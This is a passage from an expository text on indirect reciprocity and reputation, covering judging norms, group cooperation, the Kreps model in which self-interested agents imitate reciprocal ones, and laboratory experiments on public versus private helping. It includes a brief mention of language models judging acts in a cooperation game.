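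If mistakes are very rare, the leading eight are stable whenever b is greater than c. More frequent mistakes make stability harder to achieve. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* derives the condition for "stern judging", under which observers also condemn anyone who helps a recipient with a bad reputation. It allows for three errors: intended help may fail, observers may mistake a refusal for help, and they may assign the opposite of the reputation an agent has earned. If each error happens 10 percent of the time, b/c must exceed 1/(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8), or about 1.5. At 20 percent each, it must exceed 2.6, slightly more than the 2.5 in the running example.

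These rules also require more information. Image scoring is a first-order rule, so an observer needs to know only what the donor did. Stern judging and the simplest form of standing are second-order rules, so the observer must also know the recipient's reputation. The other six of the leading eight are third-order rules, which also use the donor's earlier reputation.

This is easy if everyone shares an up-to-date list of who is good and who is bad, as the basic theory assumes. Without a list, Ada has to work out who is good from the records. To judge Ben's last five acts, she needs the reputations of five recipients, and to judge those recipients by their own last five acts, she needs up to 25 more. Observers who see different things may also disagree about who is good.

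Nowak and Sigmund thought standing was a good approximation to how human communities work, but they worried about onlookers who see a refusal without knowing the reason. Such an onlooker might lower Ben's standing for refusing Dan, then refuse Ben and lose standing in turn. They thought image scoring had the advantage of being less demanding.

### Groups with one bad member

Many collective projects involve more than two people, and a contributor can't exclude one member from the benefits. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such groups. In its main model, three agents each choose whether to put 1 point into a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor R and split equally among all three. With R = 2, each agent gains 1 point if everyone contributes, but a lone free-rider gains 1.33.

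Wei and colleagues checked all 262,144 combinations of a way of judging and a way of acting. With R = 2 and error rates of 2 percent, 656 combinations were stable and sustained some cooperation. Of these, 128 kept payoffs above 90 percent of the maximum, and only these survived when R fell to 1.1. All 128 share a rule that Wei and colleagues summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". An agent contributes if both of the others have good reputations, and an agent with a good reputation keeps its point if exactly one of the others has a bad reputation. Observers approve of both choices.

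One bad member is reason enough to stop contributing because, when free-riders are rare, a free-rider nearly always lands in a group with two good agents. If those two tolerate one bad member, the free-rider gains 1.33 points every time. Groups with two bad members hardly ever form, so what agents do in them makes little difference, and the 128 combinations differ on this point. The drawback of the rule is that when Ben withholds his contribution from a group, Carla loses her share as well, whereas in the donation game his refusal to help Dan affects only Dan.

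In the donation game, the share of agents with good reputations settles at the same level wherever it starts. Under 12 of the 128 combinations, it can instead fall to almost zero and stay there if it starts below a tipping point. This happens when agents with bad reputations can recover only by interacting with agents who have good ones, or can hardly recover at all, and when observers wrongly condemn people much more often than they wrongly approve of them.

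Wei and colleagues also asked two language models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge acts in the three-player game. Without guidance, both models approved of nearly all contributions and disapproved of nearly all refusals, much as image scorers would. When the prompt summarised the leading eight norms, they accepted refusals more often if both of the other players had bad reputations. If only one did, they accepted a refusal in a minority of cases.

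### Which information people use

Experiments with people have produced mixed results. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) reviews several. Milinski and colleagues showed some donors only how a recipient had treated others (first-order information), and showed other donors how those others had behaved too (second-order information). The extra information made no difference to how donors treated someone who had refused to help. Ule and colleagues let donors buy second-order information for a small price. Among people who helped conditionally, about twice as many relied only on first-order information as used both kinds.

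Participants in other experiments took more interest in the context. In a helping game run by Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2015) and reported in *Reputation-based cooperation*, donors often asked for second-order information, especially when they wanted to know why a recipient had refused someone. They generally helped those who had refused selfish people and withheld help from those who had refused helpful ones. Many participants still looked only at first-order information, while a substantial minority consistently used both. Bolton and colleagues, whose work Tateishi and Imada also review, found that people cooperated most when second-order information was available.

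In three of the studies that Tateishi and Imada review, including Swakman and colleagues' study, people tended to use second-order information about someone who had refused to help, but not about someone who had helped. This requires less information than checking both, and it is enough for the simplest standing rule because helping always earns a good reputation under that rule.

It is less clear that people approve of justified refusals. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked three groups of 200 people in Japan to rate a donor from 3 to 15. One group read about a restaurant worker asked by a colleague to take over a night shift, another about a neighbour asked for advice, and the third about a donation game. The median ratings were as follows.

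| What the donor did | Night shift | Advice | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A rating of 9 is exactly the middle of the scale, and the ratings for refusing a bad recipient clustered there. A mixture of image scorers and people who use standing should have produced two peaks, one low and one high. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that people withhold judgement. If that means they leave the donor's reputation as it was, a donor with a good reputation can refuse a defector without losing it, as under the leading eight. If it means they think somewhat less of the donor, refusing still harms the donor.

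Tateishi and Imada had 604 people in Japan rate donors in 16 scenarios. These raters also judged a donor more harshly for refusing a good recipient than for refusing a bad one, whether or not the donor and recipient belonged to their own group. For donors who had helped, the recipient's reputation mattered more when both donor and recipient were in the rater's own group. Participants gave up nothing by rating donors, so the ratings are weaker evidence of whom people will actually help than decisions in a game are.

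We can use the two-to-one ratio from Ule and colleagues to estimate what a self-interested agent would do in a population that judges in both ways. If two thirds of reciprocal agents judge like image scorers and the other third excuse Ben for refusing Dan, then by refusing Dan he saves 6 points now and loses r × q × 10 later, instead of r × q × 15. He gains by helping Carla if r × q is above 0.4 and by refusing Dan if it is below 0.6. Between these values he helps Carla and refuses Dan, as a reciprocal agent would. Above 0.6 the later loss from refusing Dan is larger than the saving, so he helps Dan as well. This rough calculation assumes everyone agrees about Dan, but it suggests that making records more visible could lead self-interested agents to help known defectors.

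## Why self-interested agents imitate reciprocal ones

In a donation game the recipient makes no decision, so a self-interested donor has no direct reason to care whether the recipient is reliable. In many real dealings, such as shipping goods before being paid or lending a neighbour a ladder, one person depends on what the other does next, and the other's record helps to predict it. Self-interested partners then avoid agents with bad records to protect themselves, which gives a self-interested agent a much stronger reason to keep a good record.

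*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) works out this idea for two players who meet a fixed number of times. If it is common knowledge that both are self-interested, they should never cooperate. Both defect in the last round because nothing follows it. Their choices in the round before can't change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Yet people in experiments usually cooperate for much of such games.

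Kreps and colleagues showed that a self-interested player gains by imitating a reciprocal one if its partner sees even a small chance that it is committed to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. The player keeps up the imitation until near the end of the game, because a single unprovoked defection would reveal that it is self-interested and end the cooperation.

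### Two meetings

The end of the game in the 1982 model is too complicated to work through by hand because both players choose simultaneously and each may be testing the other. The same logic applies in a simpler game, similar to the chain-store game in Kreps and Wilson (1982), *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, where an established firm can fight any competitor that enters its market, but only at a loss.

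Suppose Ben meets n partners, one after another, and everybody knows n. Each partner decides whether to give up 6 points so that Ben gains 15. If the partner helps, Ben then decides whether to do the same for the partner. With probability r, Ben is reciprocal and always returns help. Otherwise he is self-interested. The partners are all self-interested, can't tell which type Ben is, and never meet him again.

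A partner who helps loses 6 points for certain and gets 15 if Ben returns the help, so helping gains points on average when the chance that he does is above 6/15 = 0.4. If Ben's record is hidden, a self-interested Ben never returns help, because no later partner will find out. Partners therefore help only if r is at least 0.4.

The second partner, Carla, can now see what Ben did with the first partner, Ada. With r = 0.2, nobody would help Ben if his record were hidden. A self-interested Ben will keep his points in the second meeting whatever happens, so Carla helps only if she thinks the chance that he is reciprocal is at least 0.4.

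What should a self-interested Ben do after Ada has helped him? If Carla expected him to return help for certain, a return would tell her nothing. She would still put the chance at 0.2 and refuse, and Ben would have wasted 6 points. If she expected him never to return help, a return would convince her that he was reciprocal, and he could earn 15 points by spending 6. Neither plan survives once Carla expects it, so in equilibrium he returns help with some probability s in between. This probability has to raise Carla's belief to exactly 0.4:

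0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8s) = 0.4, so s = 0.375

Carla is then indifferent between helping and refusing. Ben must be indifferent too, or he would not randomise. He loses 6 points by returning Ada's help and gains 15 if Carla helps him, so Carla must help with probability 6/15 = 0.4. The 0.375 could equally be the share of self-interested people in Ben's position who return the help, with no individual randomising.

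Ada can work out in advance that the chance of Ben returning her help is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. This is above 0.4, so she helps him and gains 1.5 points on average. If Ben doesn't return her help, Carla knows that he is self-interested and gives him nothing.

### Longer series

Ada would help at even lower values of r. Ben's behaviour makes the total chance of a return r/0.4, and she needs this to be at least 0.4, so r must be at least 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. An earlier partner would in turn need r/0.16 to be at least 0.4, which gives 0.064. Every additional meeting multiplies the threshold by 0.4, so the first of n partners helps when

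r ≥ (c/b)^n

This is 16 percent for two meetings and about 1 percent for five. With r = 0.2 and five meetings, the game goes as follows, provided Ben has returned all help so far.

| Meeting | Lowest belief at which the partner helps | Partner's belief that Ben is reciprocal | Chance that the partner helps | Chance that a self-interested Ben returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
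| 2 | 2.6% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 16% | 20% | 100% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

In the first three meetings, a self-interested Ben behaves just as a reciprocal one would, so partners learn nothing about which he is. Their belief that he is reciprocal rises only if he returns help in the fourth meeting, when a self-interested agent might not. If there were 50 meetings, he would return help in the first 48. With r = 0.05, the uncertain stretch would cover the last four meetings, and with r above 0.4, only the last.

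A visible record can help or hurt a self-interested Ben, depending on r. At r = 0.2, he earns an average of 42 points over the five meetings if his record is visible and nothing if it is hidden, because partners help him only when they can see his record. At r = 0.5, partners would help him even if his record were hidden. He could then take 15 points from each of them, for a total of 75, whereas with a visible record he returns help four times and earns 51.

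### Why so few reciprocal agents are enough

With five meetings, Ben's game needs only about 1 percent reciprocal agents. The donation game needs at least 40 percent even when everyone sees the record, because r × q must be greater than c/b. Ben's game needs fewer because every partner punishes a refusal, not only the reciprocal ones. Even if Carla has no interest in fairness, she won't help Ben after he has refused Ada, because she knows she would lose 6 points. Reciprocal agents only need to be common enough that a good record might belong to one of them. If r were zero and everyone knew it, Ben's record would predict nothing and nobody would help him, however long the series.

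The low threshold therefore depends on the recipient having a choice to make after receiving help. It also requires Ada to believe that reciprocal agents exist, and to foresee that a self-interested Ben will imitate them because he foresees how Carla will react.

### What the original proof needs

In the 1982 model, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of N rounds, and one of them believes with probability δ that the other can only play tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on N. So in a long enough game, the players cooperate in nearly every round.

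The proof compares what a self-interested player gains by defecting with what it loses. Defecting reveals that the player is self-interested, and both players then defect for the rest of the game, so it gains from exploiting its partner in at most one round. If it keeps copying tit-for-tat, its partner has reason to keep cooperating. The partner risks being exploited once, but with probability δ it gets the benefits of mutual cooperation in every remaining round, which outweighs the risk if enough rounds remain. With the payoffs of the running example (g = l = 2/3), the proof shows that a self-interested player copies tit-for-tat as long as more than 6/δ + 2 rounds remain, or 32 rounds for δ = 0.2.

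This guarantee is very conservative. Kreps and colleagues mention a case in which their formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although players should defect only in the last one. Ben's game suggests that the uncertain stretch can be short even when reciprocal agents are rare, but its thresholds don't carry over exactly because the game is different.

An agent that can only play tit-for-tat is a committed agent. Kreps and colleagues also considered a type closer to the reciprocal agent used here, which prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. The result for this type is weaker, because cooperating until near the end is an equilibrium but so is never cooperating, and each player must be unsure about the other's type. If everyone knew that one player was self-interested, that player would defect in the last round. A reciprocal partner would expect this and defect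 too, and backward induction would then rule out cooperation in the earlier rounds. Ben's game avoids this problem because he decides whether to return help after he has received it.

In the paper, a self-interested player may imitate a reciprocal one even when the partner is not fooled. Suppose Ben is self-interested and his partner knows it, but Ben isn't sure that the partner knows. Ben keeps imitating in the hope of deceiving the partner, and the partner pretends to be deceived because this brings a better payoff than exposing him. Cooperation breaks down from the start only if Ben's self-interest is common knowledge, meaning that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

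### Do beliefs about types matter?

Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) tested the model by varying what people had reason to believe about their partners. Everyone made 200 choices. One group played 20 games of ten rounds, with the same partner throughout each game, and another played 200 single rounds with changing partners. Two more groups played ten-round games in which the partner might be a computer playing tit-for-tat, with a 50 percent chance in one group and a 0.1 percent chance in the other.

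*Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reports that people cooperated most when they were likely to be playing against a computer and least in single-round games. By the end of the session, more than 60 percent cooperated in the first round of the ten-round games and fewer than 10 percent in the last. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if self-interested players were imitating reciprocal ones.

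People cooperated about as much with a 0.1 percent chance of being paired with a computer as with no computer, although even that small a chance could support cooperation in a long enough game. This is probably because they already believed some of their human partners were reciprocal, so another 0.1 percent made no difference. Andreoni and Miller conclude that these beliefs were justified. People who played single rounds could not build a reputation, but they kept cooperating at a fairly steady rate through all 200 rounds.

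The experiment shows that beliefs about partners affect cooperation, but not that anyone reasons like Ben. People who simply cooperate more when they expect cooperation would also respond to a 50 percent chance of meeting tit-for-tat.

Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated self-interested from reciprocal cooperation more directly. In their game one player moved first, and the second mover could choose one response for the last round and another for earlier rounds. Between one third and two thirds of the second movers who cooperated did so only when the game would continue. The rest returned cooperation even in the last round, as a reciprocal agent would.

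### Changing what there is to gain later

If people imitate reciprocal agents to earn later rewards, they should do so more when those rewards are bigger. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that each pair played twice. In each period, a player could take x points or give the partner 3x, so c/b was one third. The two values of x always added up to 10, but the split between periods varied at random. Each of the 110 students played 20 of these games, each with a different partner.

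A self-interested player gains from cooperating in the first period only if it makes the partner sufficiently more likely to cooperate in the second. For example, when x is 5 in both periods, the player gives up 5 points for a better chance of getting 15, so cooperating must raise the partner's probability of cooperating by at least 33 percentage points. The table compares this requirement with what the students did.

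| Value of x in periods 1 and 2 | Required rise in partner's later cooperation | Cooperation in period 1 | Cooperation in period 2 | Average joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | impossible | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 7 and 3 | 78 points | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 5 and 5 | 33 points | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 3 and 7 | 14 points | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 1 and 9 | 4 points | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

First-period cooperation stayed near 16 percent while students could gain little from it, then rose steeply once they could gain more. Many students stopped cooperating once they had nothing left to gain. In 232 pairs, both students cooperated in the first period and something was at stake in both periods. Both students defected in the second period in 127 of these pairs, and both cooperated again in only 26.

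When the first stake is small, a player risks little by cooperating with a stranger. But a self-interested player also gives up little by imitating a reciprocal one, so early cooperation is weaker evidence of who will cooperate later. Joint earnings were highest, at 32.7 points out of a possible 60, when the stake x was 4 in the first period and 6 in the second. Andreoni and Samuelson estimate that the best second stake is one and a half to two times the first.

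In a simple version of the 1982 model, with only self-interested players and tit-for-tat players, first-period cooperation should jump at the point where it becomes profitable for every self-interested player. In the results, it rose gradually instead. Andreoni and Samuelson explain this with a model in which people differ in how likely a partner must be to cooperate before they want to cooperate too.

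The second-period results are harder to explain. When x was 1, 38 percent of choices were cooperative, although no later partner would see them. The ratio of cost to benefit was the same as at higher stakes, so a fixed weight on the partner's payoff can't account for the difference. People seem more willing to be generous when they give up only a point.

### How far ahead people look

Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked players during the game how likely their partner was to cooperate in the current round. Some games lasted exactly eight rounds, while others continued with probability 7/8 after each round. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, players put the chance that their partner would cooperate in the eighth below 60 percent if they knew it was the last round, and above 95 percent if the game might continue. So people understand that a partner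 with a perfect record may defect at the end.

Aoyagi and colleagues found that players in an eight-round game expected slightly too much cooperation from their partners in the last few rounds. The researchers estimate that, for 80 percent of players, the best strategy given their beliefs involved more cooperation than the strategy that would have earned the most. This optimism slows the spread of defection to earlier rounds, so some cooperation near the end may come from players misjudging their partners.

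In an experiment that Embrey and colleagues review, Kagel and McGee had two-person teams make joint decisions in repeated games, and then read the teams' discussions. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and to defect one round earlier, but they didn't consider that their opponents might be planning the same thing. They were using one step of backward induction, whereas the theory assumes that players use as many steps as there are rounds.

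### When earlier games come to light

A tougher test of the theory removes the doubt about types. Cox and colleagues (2015) did this with a ten-round game in which one player moved first in each round, as Ben's partners do. Students played five games without knowing that anyone would see their choices later, then five more against new partners. In some sessions, each player could see everything the other had done in the first five games. In the others, only the second mover could see the first mover's history.

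Many second movers had cooperated for a while and then defected near the end of a game, as a self-interested imitator would. In Ben's game, one such defection reduces his partner's belief that he is reciprocal to zero, and nobody helps him again. Everyone also knew that both players had seen the histories, so players could hardly pretend to be deceived. Cooperation with these second movers should therefore have collapsed.

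Instead, Embrey and colleagues note that people cooperated more when the second movers' histories were visible. The overall increase was modest and of borderline statistical significance, but there was no sign of a collapse. Of the first movers who had usually started by defecting, 73 percent switched to usually starting by cooperating when they could see the second mover's history, compared with 32 percent when they could not. None of the second movers who had been classed as imitators switched to defecting from the start.

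First movers who had been trusting became less so when a partner's history showed mostly defection. But they seem to have used the history to estimate how long the partner would cooperate, whereas the theory assumes they use it to judge whether the partner is reciprocal at all. By their reasoning, someone who cooperated for eight rounds last time and then defected is a good partner for about seven rounds. Cox and colleagues show that this way of thinking can sustain a lot of cooperation. If a first mover thinks the partner is equally likely to stop at any point, the first mover does best by cooperating until the last round.

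The result counts against the strict version of the theory, in which proof of self-interest ends cooperation. The broader idea still stands, because a self-interested agent gains by cooperating until near the end and partners respond to its record. But partners are much more forgiving than in Ben's game, and a history with a bad ending can reassure a wary partner.

### Four hundred games

As players get better at anticipating the end, they should defect earlier and earlier until cooperation disappears. Short experiments have produced mixed results on this. In a study by Selten and Stoecker, as summarised by Embrey and colleagues, the round in which players intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th. In Andreoni and Miller's ten-round games, the first defection came later as players gained experience, at least when they had no computer partners or met them half the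 time.

*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) followed players for far longer, with 94 people playing up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Players saw their partner's moves within a game, but partners were anonymous and changed at random after each game, so no player's record carried over to the next. The payoffs were those of a donation game with c/b = 0.5.

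Mao and colleagues found that defection spread from the last round to the ninth and eighth over about a week, then stopped spreading to earlier rounds. Fifty-eight players had learned to defect shortly before the end. The other 36, whom they call resilient cooperators, almost never defected first, even though they kept meeting people who did. Overall, players cooperated in more than 84 percent of their choices.

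Resilient cooperators make it risky to defect early. A self-interested player who defects in round 5 loses five rounds of cooperation if the partner would have cooperated to the end. In a simulation with 40 percent resilient cooperators, self-interested agents that learned from their past opponents settled on defecting around round 8, close to what the human players did, and cooperation remained stable for at least 4,000 games. With no resilient cooperators, defection spread back to the first round, and the critical share of resilient cooperators was about 10 percent.

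That 10 percent is far more than the 0.1 percent that (c/b)^n gives for ten meetings at c/b = 0.5. But the games differ. Mao and colleagues' players moved simultaneously, and the simulated agents learned from experience, whereas Ben's partners reason backward from the last meeting. People also seem to learn more than they calculate, so 10 percent is probably the better guide for them, though it comes from a simulation of one set of payoffs.

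The long experiment also gives a stricter measure of r than a single session could. More than 40 percent of players looked like conditional cooperators at first, but some gave up after being exploited for several days. Those who held out earned significantly less than the others on every day after the first. Some of them told Mao and colleagues that they wanted a good outcome for both players or would have felt guilty about defecting first, while others thought cooperation was in their own interest because the experiment was long. Players could have guessed that they would meet the same people again, so even some of the resilient cooperators may have been self-interested.

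## What people do when their record is shown or hidden

Some people who cooperate to the end of a long game may still hope that cooperating will benefit them later. In the Zurich helping game, Engelmann and Fischbacher could tell these people apart from those who would cooperate anyway, because each student played half of the periods with a public score and half with a private one.

All the students knew about the switch from the start, so none had reason to feel unlucky about it and help less. Donors helped at the following rates.

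| | Recipient's score is public | Recipient's score is private |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor's score is public** | 74% | 69% |
| **Donor's score is private** | 37% | 32% |

Donors helped about twice as often when their own scores were public, a difference of 37 percentage points. The same students played in both conditions, so this difference measures how much more they helped strategically, to build a reputation.

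Donors in the bottom row had no reputation to build. When the recipient's score was private, they also knew nothing about that person, so they could not be reciprocating. They still helped 32 percent of the time in these cases, perhaps out of altruism or because each act of help adds 9 points to the total. The rate ranged from 13 to 47 percent across sessions, so the average is only a rough guide.

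The 37 percent figure covers recipients with both good and bad public scores. Donors with private scores never helped a recipient whose score was 0 or 1, and they helped more often as the score rose. This correlation was positive in all five sessions, which would happen by chance about once in 32 times. Engelmann and Fischbacher call this pure indirect reciprocity.

Donors helped recipients with higher scores more, as Levine's model predicts, since a high score is a sign of altruism. They also treated recipients with private scores almost like those with average scores, as the model implies. Donors who wanted to even out earnings should have helped recipients with higher scores less, because those recipients generally earned more.

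### What a good score was worth

Engelmann and Fischbacher calculated how many points per period a student could expect to gain by keeping each public score. Students were donors in about half of the periods, so keeping a score of 4 out of 5 meant giving up 0.5 × 6 × 4/5 = 2.4 points per period. The expected net gain was 2.42 points per period, which implies that recipients with this score got help about 64 percent of the time. The same calculation gives the other rates in the table.

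| Public score | Implied chance of getting help | Net points per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.39 |
| 4 | 64% | 2.42 |
| 5 | 66% | 1.92 |

Helping every time instead of never raised a student's chance of getting help by 66 percentage points, well above the 40 points needed to make up for the cost of helping when c/b = 0.4. But a score of 4 out of 5 was the most profitable in every session, because donors were nearly as generous to people who had refused once as to people with perfect scores.

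The students seem to have noticed this, as the most common public score was 4, while the most common private score was 0. Donors with public scores became more likely to help when their own score fell below 4 and less likely when it rose above 4, but donors with private scores did neither.

Donors with public scores also helped much less often when they had little left to gain. Their rate of helping averaged more than 70 percent in each half of the experiment but dropped to 29 percent in the last period of each half. Nearly all of the drop came from the students whose helping depended most on being seen. Donors with private scores reduced their helping much less, which suggests that few of them had been helping in the hope of encouraging others.

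Public scores also made donors less selective. In Engelmann and Fischbacher's statistical model, the recipient's score had about a third less influence on donors whose own scores were public. Some donors presumably protected their scores by helping people they would have refused in private. This gives some support to the earlier calculation in which more visible records led self-interested agents to help known defectors.

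### Strategic and reciprocal people

Engelmann and Fischbacher called students strongly strategic if their helping rate at least doubled when their score was public and, separately, reciprocal if they clearly helped people with higher scores more often. Of the 80 students, 43 were strongly strategic, including the 20 who never helped in private, and 39 were reciprocal.

| Type of student | Number | Earnings relative to the session average |
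|---|---|---|
| Strongly strategic, not reciprocal | 23 | 1.23 |
| Strongly strategic, reciprocal | 20 | 1.14 |
| Weakly or not strategic, not reciprocal | 18 | 0.87 |
| Weakly or not strategic, reciprocal | 19 | 0.69 |

Being strategic was almost unrelated to being reciprocal. About half of the strongly strategic students were reciprocal, as were about half of the others. Reciprocal and self-interested agents are separate types in most models, but many of these students behaved partly like both.

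The earnings gap comes mostly from what students did in private. Strongly strategic students helped about 67 percent of the time when their scores were public, not much less than the others, so they received plenty of help. Each student was a donor with a private score about 20 times, and a student who always helped in those rounds gave up 120 points. This is a lot compared with the 194 points the average student gained in the whole experiment.

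Reciprocal students also earned less, but the difference was not statistically significant. If higher earnings helped a type spread, the strongly strategic students who did not reciprocate would have the advantage.

### The experimenter can still see

Private scores were hidden from other players, but the software recorded every choice, and students may have wanted to look good to the researchers. Engelmann and Fischbacher cite a 1996 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues in which people gave significantly less to a stranger when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. They add that switching between public and private scores might have made students more aware that somebody could see their choices, or got them into the habit of guarding their reputation.

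Engelmann and Fischbacher reply that these may be reasons why people reciprocate when they have nothing to gain, but that such people are still reciprocating. Their reply is fair if the question is whether reciprocity occurs without material incentives, but the 32 and 37 percent figures may still be too high to predict what people do when they are truly alone.

Students may have helped in private because they felt watched by the experimenter, but this does not weaken the evidence for strategic reputation building. The experimenter could see everyone's choices in both conditions, so feeling watched can't explain why helping doubled when scores became public. If it raised the private rates, the true effect of visibility is larger than the measured one. Many students evidently did not mind looking selfish to the experimenter, since about 40 percent of private scores were 0.

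Outside the laboratory, members of an online community also showed indirect reciprocity in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment* (van Apeldoorn and Schram, 2016). But people in such communities may have reputations of their own to protect, so we cannot infer from this result how they would act if no one could see what they did.

### When every score is public

In Seinen and Schram's earlier helping game, all scores were public except in a control condition that had no scores. They report in *Social status and group norms* (2006) that many donors responded to how often recipients had helped others. Donors seemed to have a standard for how often a recipient should have helped. Members of the same group developed similar standards, but these differed between groups. A score that earned help in one group might therefore have been too low in another.

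Many of these donors also considered their own scores. In a 2001 version of the paper, Seinen and Schram classed 36 percent of participants as altruists and 11 percent as egoists. In Zurich, only 4 of the 80 students always helped, and only one never helped. The two experiments used different criteria, but some of Seinen and Schram's altruists would probably have helped less if their scores had been private.

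### When people know little about their partners

In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) tested what happens when people know much less than they did in Zurich, where public scores covered a donor's last five choices. Their 344 students played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earned 20 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 cents and the cooperator nothing. These payoffs are equivalent to a donation game with a cost of 10 cents and a benefit of 20 cents, so c/b = 0.5. After each round, the game had a 90 percent chance of continuing.

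Students who kept the same partner throughout a game cooperated more than half of the time. Other students, in groups of 14, changed partners at random after every round and knew nothing about their partners' pasts. About 43 percent of them cooperated in the first round, but cooperation averaged 7.5 percent over the whole session.

The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that cooperation among strangers like these is theoretically possible, because people may fear that a single defection will spread through the group and eventually return to them. In practice, this fear was not enough to sustain cooperation, even in groups of six, where a defection should return to its source much sooner.

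Duffy and Ochs then showed one set of students what their partner had done in the previous round. They showed another set the average payoff of their partner and the partner's previous opponent, which revealed whether either of them had defected but not always who. Cooperation stayed below 20 percent in both cases, and only the payoff information raised it by a statistically significant amount compared with no information.

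A single past action may be too little to build a reputation on, because the next partner could not tell a student who had just defected against a known defector from one who always defected. The payoffs were also less favourable than in Zurich. At c/b = 0.5, at least half of the population must respond to a visible record for a good record to be worth keeping.

Most students were willing to cooperate if enough others did, so a shortage of willing cooperators was probably not the main problem. In three additional sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked students how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would too. Depending on the session, between 50 and 79 percent gave a number, and the rest said they would never cooperate. The median number was 8. When the same students then played with changing partners, they cooperated only 4.3 percent of the time, so too few cooperated to bring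 in those who were waiting for others.

Zurich donors helped much more often than this even when both scores were private. One reason may be that the recipient in a donation game makes no decision, so a donor never has to worry that the recipient will take advantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a generous player may defect if they expect the partner to defect.

More recently, Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse found in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation* that showing players their partner's past play did not necessarily raise cooperation. They estimate that some players always defected, with or without this information. The others played tit-for-tat when they lacked it and responded to their partner's past play when they had it.

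### How others judge a visible good deed

If many people are generous only when others can see, observers have reason to doubt the motives behind public generosity. Simpson and Willer tested both parts of this idea in *Altruism and Indirect Reciprocity* (2008). They first classified people as egoists or altruists, much as one might distinguish low from high SVO angles. Egoists were generous only when a good reputation could benefit them, while altruists tended to be generous either way.

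In a second study, participants could reward other people for being generous. They gave smaller rewards for generous acts that could have improved the giver's reputation than for private ones. Altruists rewarded generosity more than egoists did, and egoists were more suspicious of public generosity. Simpson and Willer attribute this to altruists paying less attention to reputational incentives. Egoists may also assume that other people's motives are like their own.

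*The Presence of Others, Prosocial Traits, Machiavellianism* found a similar difference between people when it asked participants to volunteer for charity work either publicly or anonymously. Prosocial traits had much the same influence in both conditions, but the influence of Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own benefit, depended strongly on whether the request was public or anonymous.

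The Zurich data show how little a public act of help can reveal. A quarter of the students never helped in private, but these students helped 67 percent of the time in public, compared with about 75 percent for everyone else. Suppose Ada sees one of the 80 students help in public. The probability that this student belongs to the quarter who never help in private falls from 25 percent to

0.25 × 0.67 / (0.25 × 0.67 + 0.75 × 0.75) = 0.23

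So Ada learns almost nothing about what this student does in private.

People also use other clues to judge motive. *When it pays to be kind* reports three experiments in which observers gave smaller rewards, such as a share of a bonus, to people who had been kind to someone powerful. The observers considered why they thought the person had been kind, and people have an obvious selfish reason to be kind to someone powerful.

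This suspicion makes a visible good record less valuable. Suppose observers reward public generosity only two thirds as much as the simple theory assumes. In the running example, the expected return from one act of help then falls from r × q × 15 to r × q × 10, so a self-interested agent needs r × q above 0.6 instead of 0.4 to gain by helping. But a hidden good deed normally earns no reward. The greatest reward should go to someone whose generosity is discovered even though they seem to have expected it to stay secret.

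### When more of life becomes public

Hong, Lam and colleagues (2022) argue in *Prosocial Behavior in Public and Private Spheres* that people may not behave better overall when ratings, cameras and social networks make more of their behaviour visible. They call behaviour private when only the people directly involved see it, as in a family or friendship, so it is less hidden than a private score in Zurich.

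One of their experiments illustrates the argument. A participant can help five recipients, and five observers later judge how generous the participant has been. The recipients are split into a public group and a private group, and the participant decides separately for each group whether to help everyone in it or no one. All five observers see the public decision. The number who see the private decision equals the number of recipients in the private group.

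Suppose helping each recipient takes 6 points, as in the running example. The participant can impress all five observers with 6 points (1.2 per observer) if only one recipient is in the public group, but needs 30 points (6 per observer) if all five are. Impressing each observer therefore takes the fewest points when the public group is small, so public generosity should decline as the group grows.

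A participant who is generous in private always gives up 6 points per observer. But the observers who see this have also seen the public decision, so they already have an opinion of the participant. A private good deed improves that opinion less, and a participant who has been generous in public loses less reputation by being selfish in private. Hong and colleagues connect this to moral licensing, psychologists' term for feeling freer to behave badly after behaving well.

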